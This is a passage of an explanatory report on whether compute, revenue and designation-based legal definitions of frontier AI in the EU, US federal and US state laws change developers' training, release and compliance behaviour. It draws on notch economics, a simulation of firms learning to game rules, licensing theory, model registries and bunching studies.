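# Do Legal Definitions of Frontier AI Change What Developers Do? Compute Thresholds, Company Size and Licence Status

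## What the laws define and what counts as a change in behaviour

Frontier AI laws apply only to the most capable general-purpose AI models, or to the companies that build them. The first legal definitions appeared in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 in 2023 and the European Union's AI Act in 2024. California, New York and Illinois have since passed statutes, and in June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which deals with models that have strong hacking abilities. All of these measures need a definition because a company must know whether a duty applies to it before it can respond.

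Three questions are easily confused: whether the definition covers a given developer, whether that developer then acts differently, and whether the definition caused the difference. The text of a law and a few numbers are usually enough to determine coverage. Showing that behaviour changed requires records from before and after the law. Showing that the law caused the change requires a comparison with developers, places or tasks that the law did not cover, and such comparisons are scarce for frontier AI.

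### Training compute

Most of the definitions start from training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, rather than the number performed per second. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers.

For an ordinary language model there is a simple estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

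Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments that make up its training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about 2 operations, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about 4 more.

Take Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024 as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download and run it. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

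6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That amount of compute is nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and a bit over a third of California's threshold of 10^26. Meta would have needed to train a model of the same size on about 41 trillion tokens to reach California's threshold.

The estimate covers only the main training run. For models that send each token through just part of the network, it should count only the parameters in use. The legal count can be broader. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) requires developers to add the compute for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. Reinforcement learning can take a lot of compute, because the model has to produce many attempts at a task before the developer can reward the good ones. So a model whose main run used 7 × 10^25 FLOP could still cross the threshold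 afterwards. The statute does not specify whether the compute used for those attempts counts in full, which could determine whether a developer near the threshold crosses it.

Legislators like compute for practical reasons. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that developers can measure compute and estimate it before training begins, and that other people can verify it. Capability also tends to rise with compute. However, compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. As training methods improve, developers can build strong models with less compute, so a fixed threshold gradually stops covering the models that legislators had in mind.

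### The definitions as they stand

As of December 2026, the six definitions look like this:

| Measure | Test | Revenue condition | Date of effect | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act ("general-purpose AI model with systemic risk") | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 FLOP; or a decision by the European Commission | None | 2 August 2025 for duties on general-purpose models | In force |
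| US Executive Order 14110 ("dual-use foundation model") | For reporting: above 10^26 FLOP, or above 10^23 if trained mainly on biological sequence data | None | 30 October 2023 | Revoked 20 January 2025 |
| California SB 53 ("frontier model") | Above 10^26 FLOP, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Group revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year makes the developer "large" | 1 January 2026 | In force |
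| New York RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | Same as California | Same as California | 1 January 2027 | Signed, not yet in effect |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Same as California | 1 January 2027 for disclosure statements; 1 January 2028 for safety frameworks and audits | Signed, these duties not yet in effect |
| US Executive Order 14409 ("covered frontier model") | A finding by the director of the National Security Agency, using a classified test of cyber capability | None | Signed 2 June 2026; test due by 1 August 2026 | In force, participation voluntary |

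Under the state laws, any developer that trains a model above 10^26 FLOP is a "frontier developer" and has some duties whatever its revenue. A frontier developer with revenue above $500 million is a "large frontier developer" and has more duties, including publishing a safety framework. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat both tests almost word for word.

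New York's original test was different. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes the version that the legislature passed in June 2025, in which a frontier model had to exceed both 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute cost. A "large developer" was one that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models. The governor signed that act in December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the resulting amendment on 27 March 2026, according to Pozza, Scott and White. Summaries of the RAISE Act from 2025 therefore describe a test that never took effect.

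In the EU, 10^25 FLOP is the threshold for the top category, general-purpose models with systemic risk. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, models that generate text, images or video count as general-purpose above 10^23 FLOP. A law-firm alert on Mondaq, a site that republishes legal commentary, wrongly gives 10^25 FLOP as the threshold for a "general-purpose AI model".

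### Model, company or status

Legislators have defined frontier AI by a measured property of the model, a property of the company, or a status that an authority confers. Most of the six measures combine at least two of these.

Compute is the most obvious measured property, and performance on tests is another. Executive Order 14110 used both. Its broad definition covered models with high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. Its compute figure was meant to apply only until the Department of Commerce wrote something more detailed.

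A law with two tests covers more models if it joins them with "or" than if it joins them with "and". *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* recounts how SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, moved from one to the other. The May 2024 draft covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP or models that one could reasonably expect to perform as well as a 10^26 model from 2024, so it would have included strong models trained with less compute. The final version dropped the performance test and required a training cost above $100 million as well as the compute. Models would therefore have fallen out of the category as computing got cheaper, and within a few years the two drafts would have covered different sets of models.

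Under a revenue test, a developer's legal status can change even if its models do not. The state laws add up the revenue of every company under common control, so a small laboratory with a model above 10^26 FLOP becomes a large frontier developer when a big company buys it. A start-up could also spend a billion dollars of investors' money on training and have almost no revenue. New York's original spending test would have treated it as a large developer, but the amended revenue test does not. The state laws are still not purely entity-based, meaning that they do not cover a company for its size or spending alone. A company with enormous revenue but no model above 10^26 FLOP has no duties under them.

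A model has a conferred status only once an authority grants it. Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train whether or not any official calculates the figure, but no model is a "covered frontier model" until the director of the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence agency, determines that it is one. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the text of Executive Order 14409, instructed agencies to develop a classified benchmark and choose the threshold within 60 days. That July, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that the order itself does not define the term. In the EU, the Commission can likewise decide to place a model in the systemic-risk category, even if the model falls below 10^25 FLOP, either on its own initiative or after an alert from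 its scientific panel.

A conferred status gets much of its force from how other people react to it. Executive Order 14409 sets up a voluntary arrangement in which developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing, so a designation does not itself oblige the developer to do anything. But *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, a client note by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, warns that companies that stay out may be at a disadvantage when they seek government contracts, early access to federal cybersecurity resources or a place among the trusted partners. It also tells customers to prepare for later releases. A cloud provider might prefer not to host a designated model until the government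 has finished looking at it, and a bank might ask its supplier whether the review is over. If enough people wait for official approval, the developer has to wait too, which amounts to de facto licensing even though the law requires no licence.

The choice of test also affects what outsiders can learn. The California Legislature instructed the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to consider how early a developer can tell that it is covered, how simple this is to determine, and whether anyone else can check the answer. Developers can tell early whether a compute threshold will cover them, but outsiders have more trouble checking because companies often keep the figure private. Revenue is simple to assess, and listed companies publish it. A classified test is difficult for outsiders to apply or check, while a developer can at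 least ask the government about a model still under development. Researchers can look for a suspicious number of models just under 10^26 FLOP, but they cannot do the same for a classified threshold because they do not know where it is.

New York and Illinois will have filing requirements that come close to conferring a licence. From 1 January 2027, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without a current disclosure statement on file. New York will publish a list of the companies that have filed and can fine those that have not $1,000 a day. The requirement falls short of a licence because the statement consists of names, addresses, owners and contact people, and the New York text has no procedure for rejecting a complete one. Compute and revenue still determine who has to file.

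### What a developer can do about it

A developer facing one of these lines has roughly six options, and it can take several at once.

- Comply, by publishing the documents and filing the reports that the law requires.
- Stay below the line. It could end a training run early, or get more out of less compute, for instance through distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. New York's original act had a separate clause for distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute. The amended act has no such clause.
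- Restructure. The simplest trick would be to do the training in a subsidiary with no revenue, and the common-control rule in the state laws blocks it. An investor with a large stake but no control appears to fall outside that rule.
- Withhold or delay a product, either everywhere or in one jurisdiction. In California this avoids only some of the duties. The transparency report falls due when a developer makes a model available to third parties, but a large developer's safety framework has to deal with internal use as well.
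- Lobby to move the line or to get rid of it.
- Carry on unchanged.

Lobbying deserves more attention than it usually gets in discussions of compliance, because it changes the definition itself. Legislators repeatedly amended SB 1047 after objections that it would stifle innovation, but Newsom still vetoed it. The industry split over SB 53. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly listed the AI developer Anthropic among the supporters, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opponents, and the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet as opposed unless the bill was amended. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, New York's amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%. The limit is now $1 million instead of $10 million for a company's first violation, and $3 million instead of $30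 million after that. It is hard to tell from the public record how much of that reduction came from company pressure.

There are also attempts to remove the thresholds and definitions in state laws altogether. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a June 2026 draft federal bill that would stop states from making or enforcing laws aimed at AI model development for three years. The Justice Department has had a task force for challenging state AI laws since January 2026, but Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* explains that creating it did not by itself displace any of them. Successful lobbying can be hard to detect in compliance data, because if companies get legislators to require only what they already do, later observers will find full compliance and no change in behaviour.

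A developer that does not change its behaviour might be outside the legal definition, might already do what the law requires, or might be breaking the law. These cases have very different policy implications, but an outsider may not be able to tell them apart.

### Why compliance is not enough

Even if every large frontier developer had a safety framework on its website, as SB 53 requires, that would not show that the law caused them to publish. In the findings at the start of the act, the California Legislature declared that creating, using and publishing such frameworks voluntarily was already an industry practice among major developers. The New York State Assembly bill contains nearly the same sentence. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, two years before SB 53 became law, and OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, as Rijo records. According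 to both sets of findings, some developers did not disclose enough, so if the laws affect publication, those developers are a natural place to look for the effect.

The effect of a law on a developer is the difference between what the developer did and what it would have done at the same time without the law. Nobody can observe what it would have done. A company that publishes a framework might have published it anyway. A law can also have an effect when nothing visible changes, for example if it leads a company to keep a framework it was about to drop because a rival had none.

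The standard remedy is to compare developers inside the definition with developers outside it, before and after the law:

effect ≈ (change among covered developers) − (change among uncovered developers)

In a hypothetical example, 5 of 6 covered developers published frameworks before the law and all 6 do so afterwards, a rise of 17 percentage points. Over the same period, uncovered developers went from 2 of 8 to 4 of 8, a rise of 25 points. All covered developers comply, but the law's estimated effect, the difference between the two rises, is minus 8 points, so there is no sign that the law increased publication.

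This comparison works only if the two groups would have changed in the same way without the law, and if the law did not affect the uncovered group. Neither assumption seems safe. The covered companies are richer and under closer scrutiny, so they might have changed differently anyway. The uncovered companies may copy them, or may prepare early because they expect to be covered next year. If so, the law is also changing the uncovered group, and the comparison understates its effect.

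Researchers who study US state laws would normally compare states, but that mostly fails as well. According to the alert on Mondaq, the laws in California, New York and Illinois cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states. A company that writes a framework for California publishes it on the internet, where people in Texas can also read it, so researchers can't use Texas to see what the company would have done without the law.

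Comparisons between models just above a compute threshold and models just below it are hard to interpret, even though the models should be similar in other ways. Developers choose how much compute to use, so they may have kept some models just below the threshold on purpose. There are also so few models that one company's decision could substantially change the result. Rijo cites the research group Epoch AI's count of 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 FLOP as of June 2025, from 12 developers, and far fewer are above 10^26.

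Timing provides only limited evidence that a law changed a developer's behaviour. OpenAI released a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, on the day the Illinois House passed SB 315, and designed it to match the requirements of all three states. That is decent evidence that the state laws shaped the document, but weak evidence about Illinois in particular, because SB 315 was not yet law, its framework duty does not begin until 2028, and California's duty already applied. A study that started in 2028 would miss this episode. Levi and colleagues note that the Biden White House obtained safety-testing commitments from leading developers in 2023, so even the voluntary frameworks that came before any statute may partly reflect an expectation of regulation.

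The most promising approach is probably to look for actions a company would have little reason to take without the law. In California, large frontier developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, by default every three months. If those summaries arrive, the statute is almost certainly the cause, but they are exempt from the state's public records law, so outside researchers cannot read them. A smaller test that anyone can check will be possible in Illinois, where large developers will have to provide the risk summaries in their transparency reports in a machine-readable format. Neither California nor New York requires this. If a developer that never published such files for California starts doing so when the Illinois duty applies, that would be good evidence that the law changed its behaviour,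 though only in a minor way.

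## What economic theory and simulations predict

A compute threshold is what economists call a notch, because crossing it by any amount brings the full cost of the rule. *Buenas notches* (Slemrod, 2013) describes one in the American tax system. A married couple with an income of $30,000 could claim a 50% tax credit on up to $2,000 of retirement savings, but at $30,001 the credit fell to 20%. One extra dollar of income could therefore cost the couple $600, which gave them a good reason to keep their income from going over $30,000.

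Similarly, a developer whose ideal training run is slightly above 10^26 FLOP should train a smaller model if the profit it gives up is less than the cost of complying. Outsiders can't observe that profit, but they can roughly estimate which training runs a threshold could affect with a simple calculation.

### When a developer would shrink a training run

Suppose that an AI model trained with C FLOP brings in revenue of A ln C, where A reflects how valuable extra compute is to this developer, and that each FLOP costs p:

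profit = A ln C − pC

Because revenue is logarithmic in compute, returns diminish. Each doubling of compute adds the same revenue, about 0.69A, but costs twice as much as the previous doubling. Profit is highest when the last FLOP adds as much revenue as it costs, so A/C = p and the most profitable run uses C* = A/p FLOP.

Now add a threshold T, and let C* = rT. If r is 1.2, the developer would ideally exceed the threshold by 20%. Since A = pC* = prT, stopping at T instead costs the developer

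loss = A ln r − prT + pT = pT(r ln r − r + 1)

The developer caps the run at T if this loss is smaller than the cost of compliance. Otherwise it trains the model it wanted and complies.

The term pT is the price of a run exactly at the threshold. For California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, $100 million is a reasonable guess. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and cost about $490 million, or $98 million per 10^26 FLOP. The price depends a lot on how efficiently the chips run. Epoch AI converts FLOP into dollars by calculating how many chip-hours a run needs and multiplying by the hourly price. At $2 per chip-hour, with chips running at 40% of a top speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second, 10^26 FLOP would cost about $140 million.

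Take pT = $100 million and suppose, for illustration, that compliance costs $5 million. A developer that wanted to exceed the threshold by 20% would lose only about $1.9 million by stopping at T, so it would stop there. A developer that wanted twice the threshold would lose $38.6 million by stopping at T, so it would comply instead. The break-even point is r ≈ 1.33, so only runs planned at between 1 and 1.33 times the threshold would shrink, by at most a quarter.

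Small overshoots are cheap to give up because the profit curve is nearly flat around its peak. For r close to 1, the loss is roughly pT(r − 1)²/2, so doubling the overshoot makes it about four times as expensive to give up. For the same reason, the affected range grows slowly as compliance gets more expensive:

| Compliance cost | Largest planned run that would shrink | Cut in compute for that run |
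|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 1.14 T | 13% |
| $5 million | 1.33 T | 25% |
| $10 million | 1.48 T | 32% |
| $20 million | 1.70 T | 41% |
| $50 million | 2.16 T | 54% |
| $100 million | 2.72 T | 63% |

The incentive to stay below a threshold depends on the compliance cost relative to pT, the cost of a run at the threshold. At the same price of compute, a run at the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP costs about $10 million. Compliance costing $5 million would be half of that, and developers would cap runs at the threshold if they had planned them at up to 2.16 times that size. The same compliance cost therefore gives developers near a low threshold a stronger incentive to stay below it.

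If developers behaved like this, there would be a cluster of training runs at or just below the threshold and a gap just above it. *Behavioral Responses to Notches* (Kleven and Waseem, 2012) describes the same pair of incentives for income tax in Pakistan. With a compliance cost of $5 million, though, the gap for AI would be narrow and could be hard to find. Outsiders mostly have to estimate training compute, and Epoch AI warns that its Grok 4 figures rest on public statements by xAI that are often vague. An error of a third in such an estimate would be enough to put a run on the wrong side of the gap.

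### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation's biggest omission is probably later models. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for frontier language models grows fivefold each year. At that rate, a developer planning runs at the threshold would be planning runs 1.33 times as large about two months later, so capping a run would delay the developer's duties by one model. The state laws also apply to any developer that has trained a model above 10^26 FLOP, so a company that has already crossed the threshold avoids little by keeping its next model below it. The calculation mainly applies to a developer that is about to cross the threshold for the first time and does not expect to go much further.

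Competition makes capping more expensive. If customers mostly choose the best model, a developer that stops at the threshold while its rivals continue could lose far more than $1.9 million, because the formula assumes that a slightly weaker model is only slightly less profitable.

Developers lose less profit by capping training compute if they can use substitutes for it. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that every existing compute-threshold regime bases its duties on training compute and none on inference compute, which is used to run a finished model. It also lists four ways, collected by Pistillo and Villalobos, to get frontier capabilities while staying below the threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding an existing model, and spending unusually large amounts of compute on inference. If such methods recovered half of the lost profit, the break-even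 point in the example would rise from 1.33 to 1.48. Slemrod gives an example of this kind of redesign from Chile, which taxed cars much more heavily than panel trucks. Manufacturers soon offered a panel truck with glass windows in place of the panels and upholstered seats in the back.

A developer could also cross the threshold and ignore the duties. If the worst it expected was New York's maximum penalty for a first violation, $1 million, that would be its effective cost of crossing, and it would shrink only runs planned at up to 1.14 times the threshold. A company caught breaking a safety law might also lose customers. Publishing a good safety framework might attract some, which would make the true cost of compliance lower than the bill for lawyers and staff.

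Companies also respond to what a rule makes other companies do. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), a provider and the firms that build on its model each decide how much to spend on safety. A minimum standard for the finished products has no effect on spending if the market already meets it. This matches the worry about SB 53, because California's legislators described safety frameworks as existing industry practice. If regulators instead audit the provider and make it spend more, the firms that build on its model spend less on safety, possibly nothing.

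*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a game between two companies in the same chain of development and finds that a weak minimum safety standard can lead to less safety than no rule. Other minimum standards leave both companies better off, because each can rely on the other to do its part. The full benefit requires rules for both companies, but a frontier definition typically covers only the company that trains the large model.

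Definitions can influence release decisions as well as training. The EU AI Act has exemptions for open-source models, and *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) examines how a developer responds when the regulator changes either the penalty or how open a model must be to qualify. The AI model's initial quality determines which of these changes significantly affects the release decision. The same definition could therefore change what one developer releases but not what another does.

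These models are all stylised, and none estimates how large the effect would be for a real developer. They are mainly useful for showing that the direction of the effect is not obvious.

### A simulation of firms that learn where the line is

The notch calculation assumes that the developer knows exactly where the line is. Compute thresholds come close to meeting this assumption, while the classified test in Executive Order 14409 is far from it. In *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules*, Xufeng He (2026) simulated whether firms cluster closer to a legal line when the rule is precise enough for a computer to check.

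Each simulated market had 80 firms and ran for 240 periods. In each period, every firm chose one of seven strategies, ranging from doing more than the law required to openly breaking it. The firms learned by trial and error, using a simple form of reinforcement learning that keeps a running score for each action in each situation. They also copied profitable competitors. Consumers considered price, quality and perceived risk, and a regulator audited the firms.

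The main outcome was "boundary mass", the share of firms just inside the legal line:

boundary mass = share of firms with 0 ≤ θ − x ≤ 0.045

Here x is the riskiness of a firm's conduct and θ is the legal limit, which started at 0.58. The simulation measured this share twice, once from firms' actual conduct and once from the noisy signal the regulator received. A more precise rule makes the signal less noisy, so firms can appear to have moved towards the limit even when their conduct hasn't changed.

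The paper's hypotheses were that:

- precise rules increase clustering in the signal, and increase clustering in conduct only if firms use the precision to search for the edge;
- copying may amplify profitable edge strategies;
- a regulator that keeps updating the threshold may end up chasing firms from one line to the next;
- rules designed to resist gaming mainly reduce harm and make the edge less attractive, while any drop in the use of loopholes is a separate and weaker claim.

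To test them, He ran five kinds of regulation 30 times each. The ambiguous and precise rules both had fixed thresholds. Another regulator periodically updated the threshold and the audit rate in response to harm and clustering, and a "learning" regulator chose its own changes by reinforcement learning. The anti-gaming design varied its audits at random and could also intervene when there were signs of harm, even if a firm was formally within the limit. The results are averages over the last 30% of each run:

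| Regulation | Boundary mass, conduct | Boundary mass, signal | Consumer harm | Rate of formal violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous, fixed | 0.367 | 0.281 | 0.175 | 0.223 |
| Precise, fixed | 0.411 | 0.403 | 0.202 | 0.271 |
| Precise, updated | 0.409 | 0.399 | 0.194 | 0.224 |
| Precise, learning regulator | 0.382 | 0.375 | 0.183 | 0.185 |
| Precise, anti-gaming | 0.380 | 0.373 | 0.177 | 0.211 |

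Making the rule precise raised the share of firms whose conduct was just inside the line by 4.4 percentage points, but it raised the share whose signal was just inside the line by 12.2 points. An observer who saw only the signals would have overestimated the change in behaviour almost threefold. Similarly, if frontier AI developers begin to publish exact compute figures instead of vague ones, more models may appear to be just below 10^26 FLOP even though nobody has changed a training run.

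Copying increased clustering modestly, raising boundary mass from 0.405 to 0.413 in otherwise identical settings. Updating the threshold reduced harm a little but had no reliable effect on clustering. The learning regulator did better on both but constantly changed the rules. The anti-gaming design cut boundary mass by 3.2 points and harm by 0.025 without more audits. Most of the reduction in harm came from the power to intervene on evidence of harm. When He removed that power, harm rose from 0.177 to 0.197, while removing the random audits raised it only to 0.179. Loophole use rose slightly under the anti-gaming design, from 0.114 to 0.126.

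Much of this seems to be built into the simulation's assumptions. A "precise" rule also lets firms adjust faster and copy each other more easily. When precision only made the signal cleaner, boundary mass in conduct was 0.376, barely above the result for ambiguous rules. The result also depends on what counts as close to the line. With a band of 0.080 instead of 0.045, the difference between precise and ambiguous rules shrank from 4.5 points to 1.2, and the anti-gaming design no longer reduced clustering.

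The paper states that its numbers are not estimates for any real industry. Its small p-values measure random variation between simulation runs, so they are not evidence about real firms. The simulated market also fits frontier AI poorly. Its 80 firms can learn by trial and error over 240 rounds of choices, whereas a few AI developers each make a handful of very expensive decisions under close public scrutiny. Even in a version with high penalties, nearly half of the simulated firms' choices under precise fixed rules were open violations. The simulation has no courts or lobbying, and lobbying has been one of the main ways to respond to a threshold in AI policy.

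The simulation results are not enough to conclude that governments should keep their thresholds secret. Under ambiguous rules, 37% of the simulated firms were still just inside the threshold, and He recommends using randomness to choose whom to inspect, not to keep the law itself secret. Executive Order 14409 does use a secret threshold, although its consequences are voluntary on paper.

### Licences that only compliant providers want

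Another way to prevent gaming is to make applying for a licence a bad bet for anyone who expects to fail. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, work out when this is possible. In their analysis, the regulator can't look inside an AI system and sees only how it behaves on a sample of cases, so a bad system will sometimes pass by luck.

The simplest version is a pass-or-fail test. A provider pays a fee F to apply, and earns R if it passes. A non-compliant provider that passes with probability α gains on average only if

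αR > F

In one of the paper's experiments, the fee was 15 and the most a provider could earn was 250, so a non-compliant provider should stay away unless its chance of passing is above 6%. The regulator therefore has to keep that chance at or below 6%. But if the test is so strict that compliant providers also have less than a 6% chance of passing, they stay away too.

The general version replaces pass and fail with a menu of licences, each setting how much a provider may earn given the evidence its system produces. In a good menu, no licence lets a non-compliant provider expect to recover the fee, and every compliant provider can find at least one licence worth more than the fee. Non-compliant providers then exclude themselves, without the regulator having to identify them in advance.

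The central theorem is that such a menu exists if and only if the patterns of evidence that break the rule form a closed, convex set. Roughly, convexity means that any random mixture of failing systems must also fail. This does not hold, for example, when a rule requires at least 70% accuracy for each of two groups of users. Suppose one system scores 90% for group A and 60% for group B, and another does the reverse, so both fail. A provider that sends each query to one of the two at random scores 75% for both groups and passes, although it has not improved either system. The regulator can close this gap by banning the mixtures as well, but then it also excludes honest providers whose single system scores 75% for both groups.

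This is a practical problem because lawmakers favour checklists. When a provider must meet several requirements at once, the set of failing systems is typically not convex, even if each requirement would work well alone. Singh and colleagues suggest replacing such rules with similar ones that avoid the problem, such as using a weighted average of accuracy across groups instead of accuracy for the worst-off group.

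Their experiments illustrate the theory on small problems. In one, a provider mixed three forbidden behaviours in equal parts. It got a licence when the regulator compared the result with each forbidden behaviour separately, but not when the regulator tested against all mixtures. In another, two image classifiers had to tell land birds from water birds without relying on the background. The compliant classifier's licence grew to the maximum of 250, while the other classifier never earned back its fee of 15. A fairness experiment showed that the scheme can keep out borderline providers that comply with the law. The legal limit on the gap between two groups was 0.6, and a provider with a gap of 0.5 stayed out of the market.

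None of these experiments involved decisions by real companies. The theory assumes that providers know how compliant they are, maximise expected profit and don't react to one another. It also requires repeated evidence of the outcome the regulator cares about. Regulators can get this for accuracy or bias, but they can't observe repeated AI-assisted pandemics, so for that risk they would have to rely on a proxy. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a badly chosen proxy could give weak standards false legitimacy, and that entry costs could strengthen large incumbents.

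None of the current frontier AI laws works like this, but the theory implies that a licensing system is hard to judge by its records. If the system worked perfectly, bad providers would never apply, and the regulator would refuse very few applications, but so would a regulator that approved everybody. To tell them apart, researchers would need to know about products that companies dropped or changed before applying.

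### Registration as legal infrastructure

The models so far all involve a rule about conduct or quality. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield (2026) argues that governments need a register before they set such rules, because without one they can't tell whom or what they might need to regulate. A company usually has to register before it can operate, which gives the state and the courts a name, an address and somebody to serve with legal papers. Cars, pesticides and medical devices have registers too.

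The idea of a registry goes back to *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023). Developers of models above a threshold would confidentially tell the government about each model's size, training data, training methods and known capabilities. They would not have to pass any test or meet any safety standard, but deploying or using an unregistered model would be unlawful. Registration would therefore give developers the right to operate before there were any standards for how they should do so.

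This proposal also gives a different reason for having a threshold. Hadfield and colleagues wanted it near or slightly above the capabilities of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Hadfield explains that the threshold was meant to mark the limit of what the government knew, rather than the point where models become dangerous. On this view, compute being a poor measure of risk matters less, because the threshold only decides which models the government should find out about.

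A register without consequences might change nothing, because responsible companies would register and carry on as before, and the others would not bother. Hadfield and colleagues partly accept this objection, since they expect most or all of the compliance to come from people who mean no harm. They see this as an advantage, because a developer that avoids such an easy duty draws attention to itself. That seems right only if the government has some other way to discover unregistered models. The largest frontier AI developers are already well known, so the register would be most informative about obscure or foreign developers, who are also the hardest to find.

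The proposed register would affect developers through their customers. Commercial buyers would face penalties if they failed to check that a model was registered, much as employers do if they fail to check that somebody may legally work. A foreign developer that ignored the register would have trouble selling to banks and hospitals, which would need to see a valid registration. If the government discovered a serious danger, it could suspend the registration and buyers would have to stop using the model, which Hadfield calls an "off-switch". This might require software that checks a model's status every time somebody uses it. Hadfield leaves open whether a business that downloads a model only for internal use should have to check.

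*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more detailed version of this design. Developers would register models before deployment and review their entries twice a year. Enforcement would again rely mainly on requiring third parties to use only registered models, with fines set as a percentage of the developer's annual turnover as a backup.

New York's filing requirement is a much weaker version. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a developer must renew its statement at least every two years and pay a share of the regulator's costs, but it doesn't have to disclose anything about the size, training data or capabilities of its models. The section puts no duty on buyers. A developer that never filed would owe $365,000 a year in daily fines, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in within seven hours.

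On the evidence in this section alone, the objection mostly succeeds against New York. The filing duty will produce a list of companies, but it gives them hardly any reason to train or release different models. A modest point in its favour is that filing is so cheap that few developers would go out of their way to avoid it. In the notch calculation, a duty that costs $100,000 would shrink only runs planned within about 4.5% of the threshold. The list might also matter more later. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the act gives rulemaking power to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Any rules it writes will apply to companies whose names and contacts it already has.

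The objection is much weaker against Hadfield's full proposal, but that proposal is also closer to licensing than the word "registration" suggests. Buyers would have to check a model's status and officials could suspend it, so the right to sell would depend on a continuing official decision, even if the first registration were automatic. The effect on developers would depend on when officials may suspend a model and how often they do. It would probably appear first in purchasing contracts, for instance if customers began to ask for proof of registration, and only later in what developers train.

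## What happened at regulatory lines in other industries and in AI chips

Frontier AI laws are too new to have produced much data, but other industries have had similar legal thresholds for years. Economists have studied how French firms respond to a headcount threshold and American banks to asset thresholds. US export controls on AI chips are a closer comparison, because Nvidia redesigned its products to fit within them.

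### How a bunching study works

Researchers use a bunching study to check whether an unusual number of firms sit just on the cheaper side of a legal line. Kleven (2016) explains in *Bunching* that economists developed the method to study taxes and have begun to apply it in many other fields, helped by better access to administrative data. The researcher counts the firms of each size and fits a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out sizes close to the legal line. The curve estimates how many firms of each size there would have been without the rule.

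In this invented example, a rule applies to firms with 50 or more employees:

| Employees | Firms expected from the smooth curve | Firms observed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40–44 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 45–49 | 900 | 1,200 | +300 |
| 50–54 | 810 | 580 | −230 |
| 55–59 | 730 | 660 | −70 |
| 60–64 | 660 | 660 | 0 |

There are 300 more firms than expected just below the 50-employee line and 300 fewer just above it. This suggests that 19% of the firms that would have had 50 to 59 employees (300 of 1,540) stayed below 50 because of the rule.

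The width of the gap helps to estimate what the rule costs firms. The gap ends at 60 employees, so a firm that would have chosen about 60 without the rule was presumably indifferent between complying and shrinking to 49. The profit it would lose by shrinking therefore roughly equals the cost of complying. In the notch model of AI training, a gap that ended at 1.33 times the threshold would imply a compliance cost of about $5 million.

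Regression discontinuity design compares firms just above the line with firms just below it. *Identifying Causal Effects under Kink Setting* (2024) explains that the method's assumptions fail when firms can choose their side of the line, which is a problem here as it is for AI models. A bunching study measures that choice instead.

The method depends on the smooth curve being right. In *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity*, Blomquist, Newey and colleagues (2017) show that researchers can't measure how strongly people respond to a tax from bunching alone. They also have to assume what the distribution would have looked like without the tax. In the example, perhaps 1,100 firms would have had 45 to 49 employees anyway, in which case the rule held back only 100. Data from before the rule, or from after a change in it, can help settle this. The bunching might also exist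 only in the records, because a firm with 52 employees might report 49.

### Size thresholds for French firms and American banks

Many French labour laws begin to apply when a firm has 50 employees. Garicano, Lelarge and van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, estimated the cost of these laws from data on all French firms between 1995 and 2007. They started from a standard economic model in which better managers run larger firms, so the spread of managerial talent determines how many firms are of each size. They then added the labour laws to the model and worked out how costly the laws must be to explain the firm sizes in the data.

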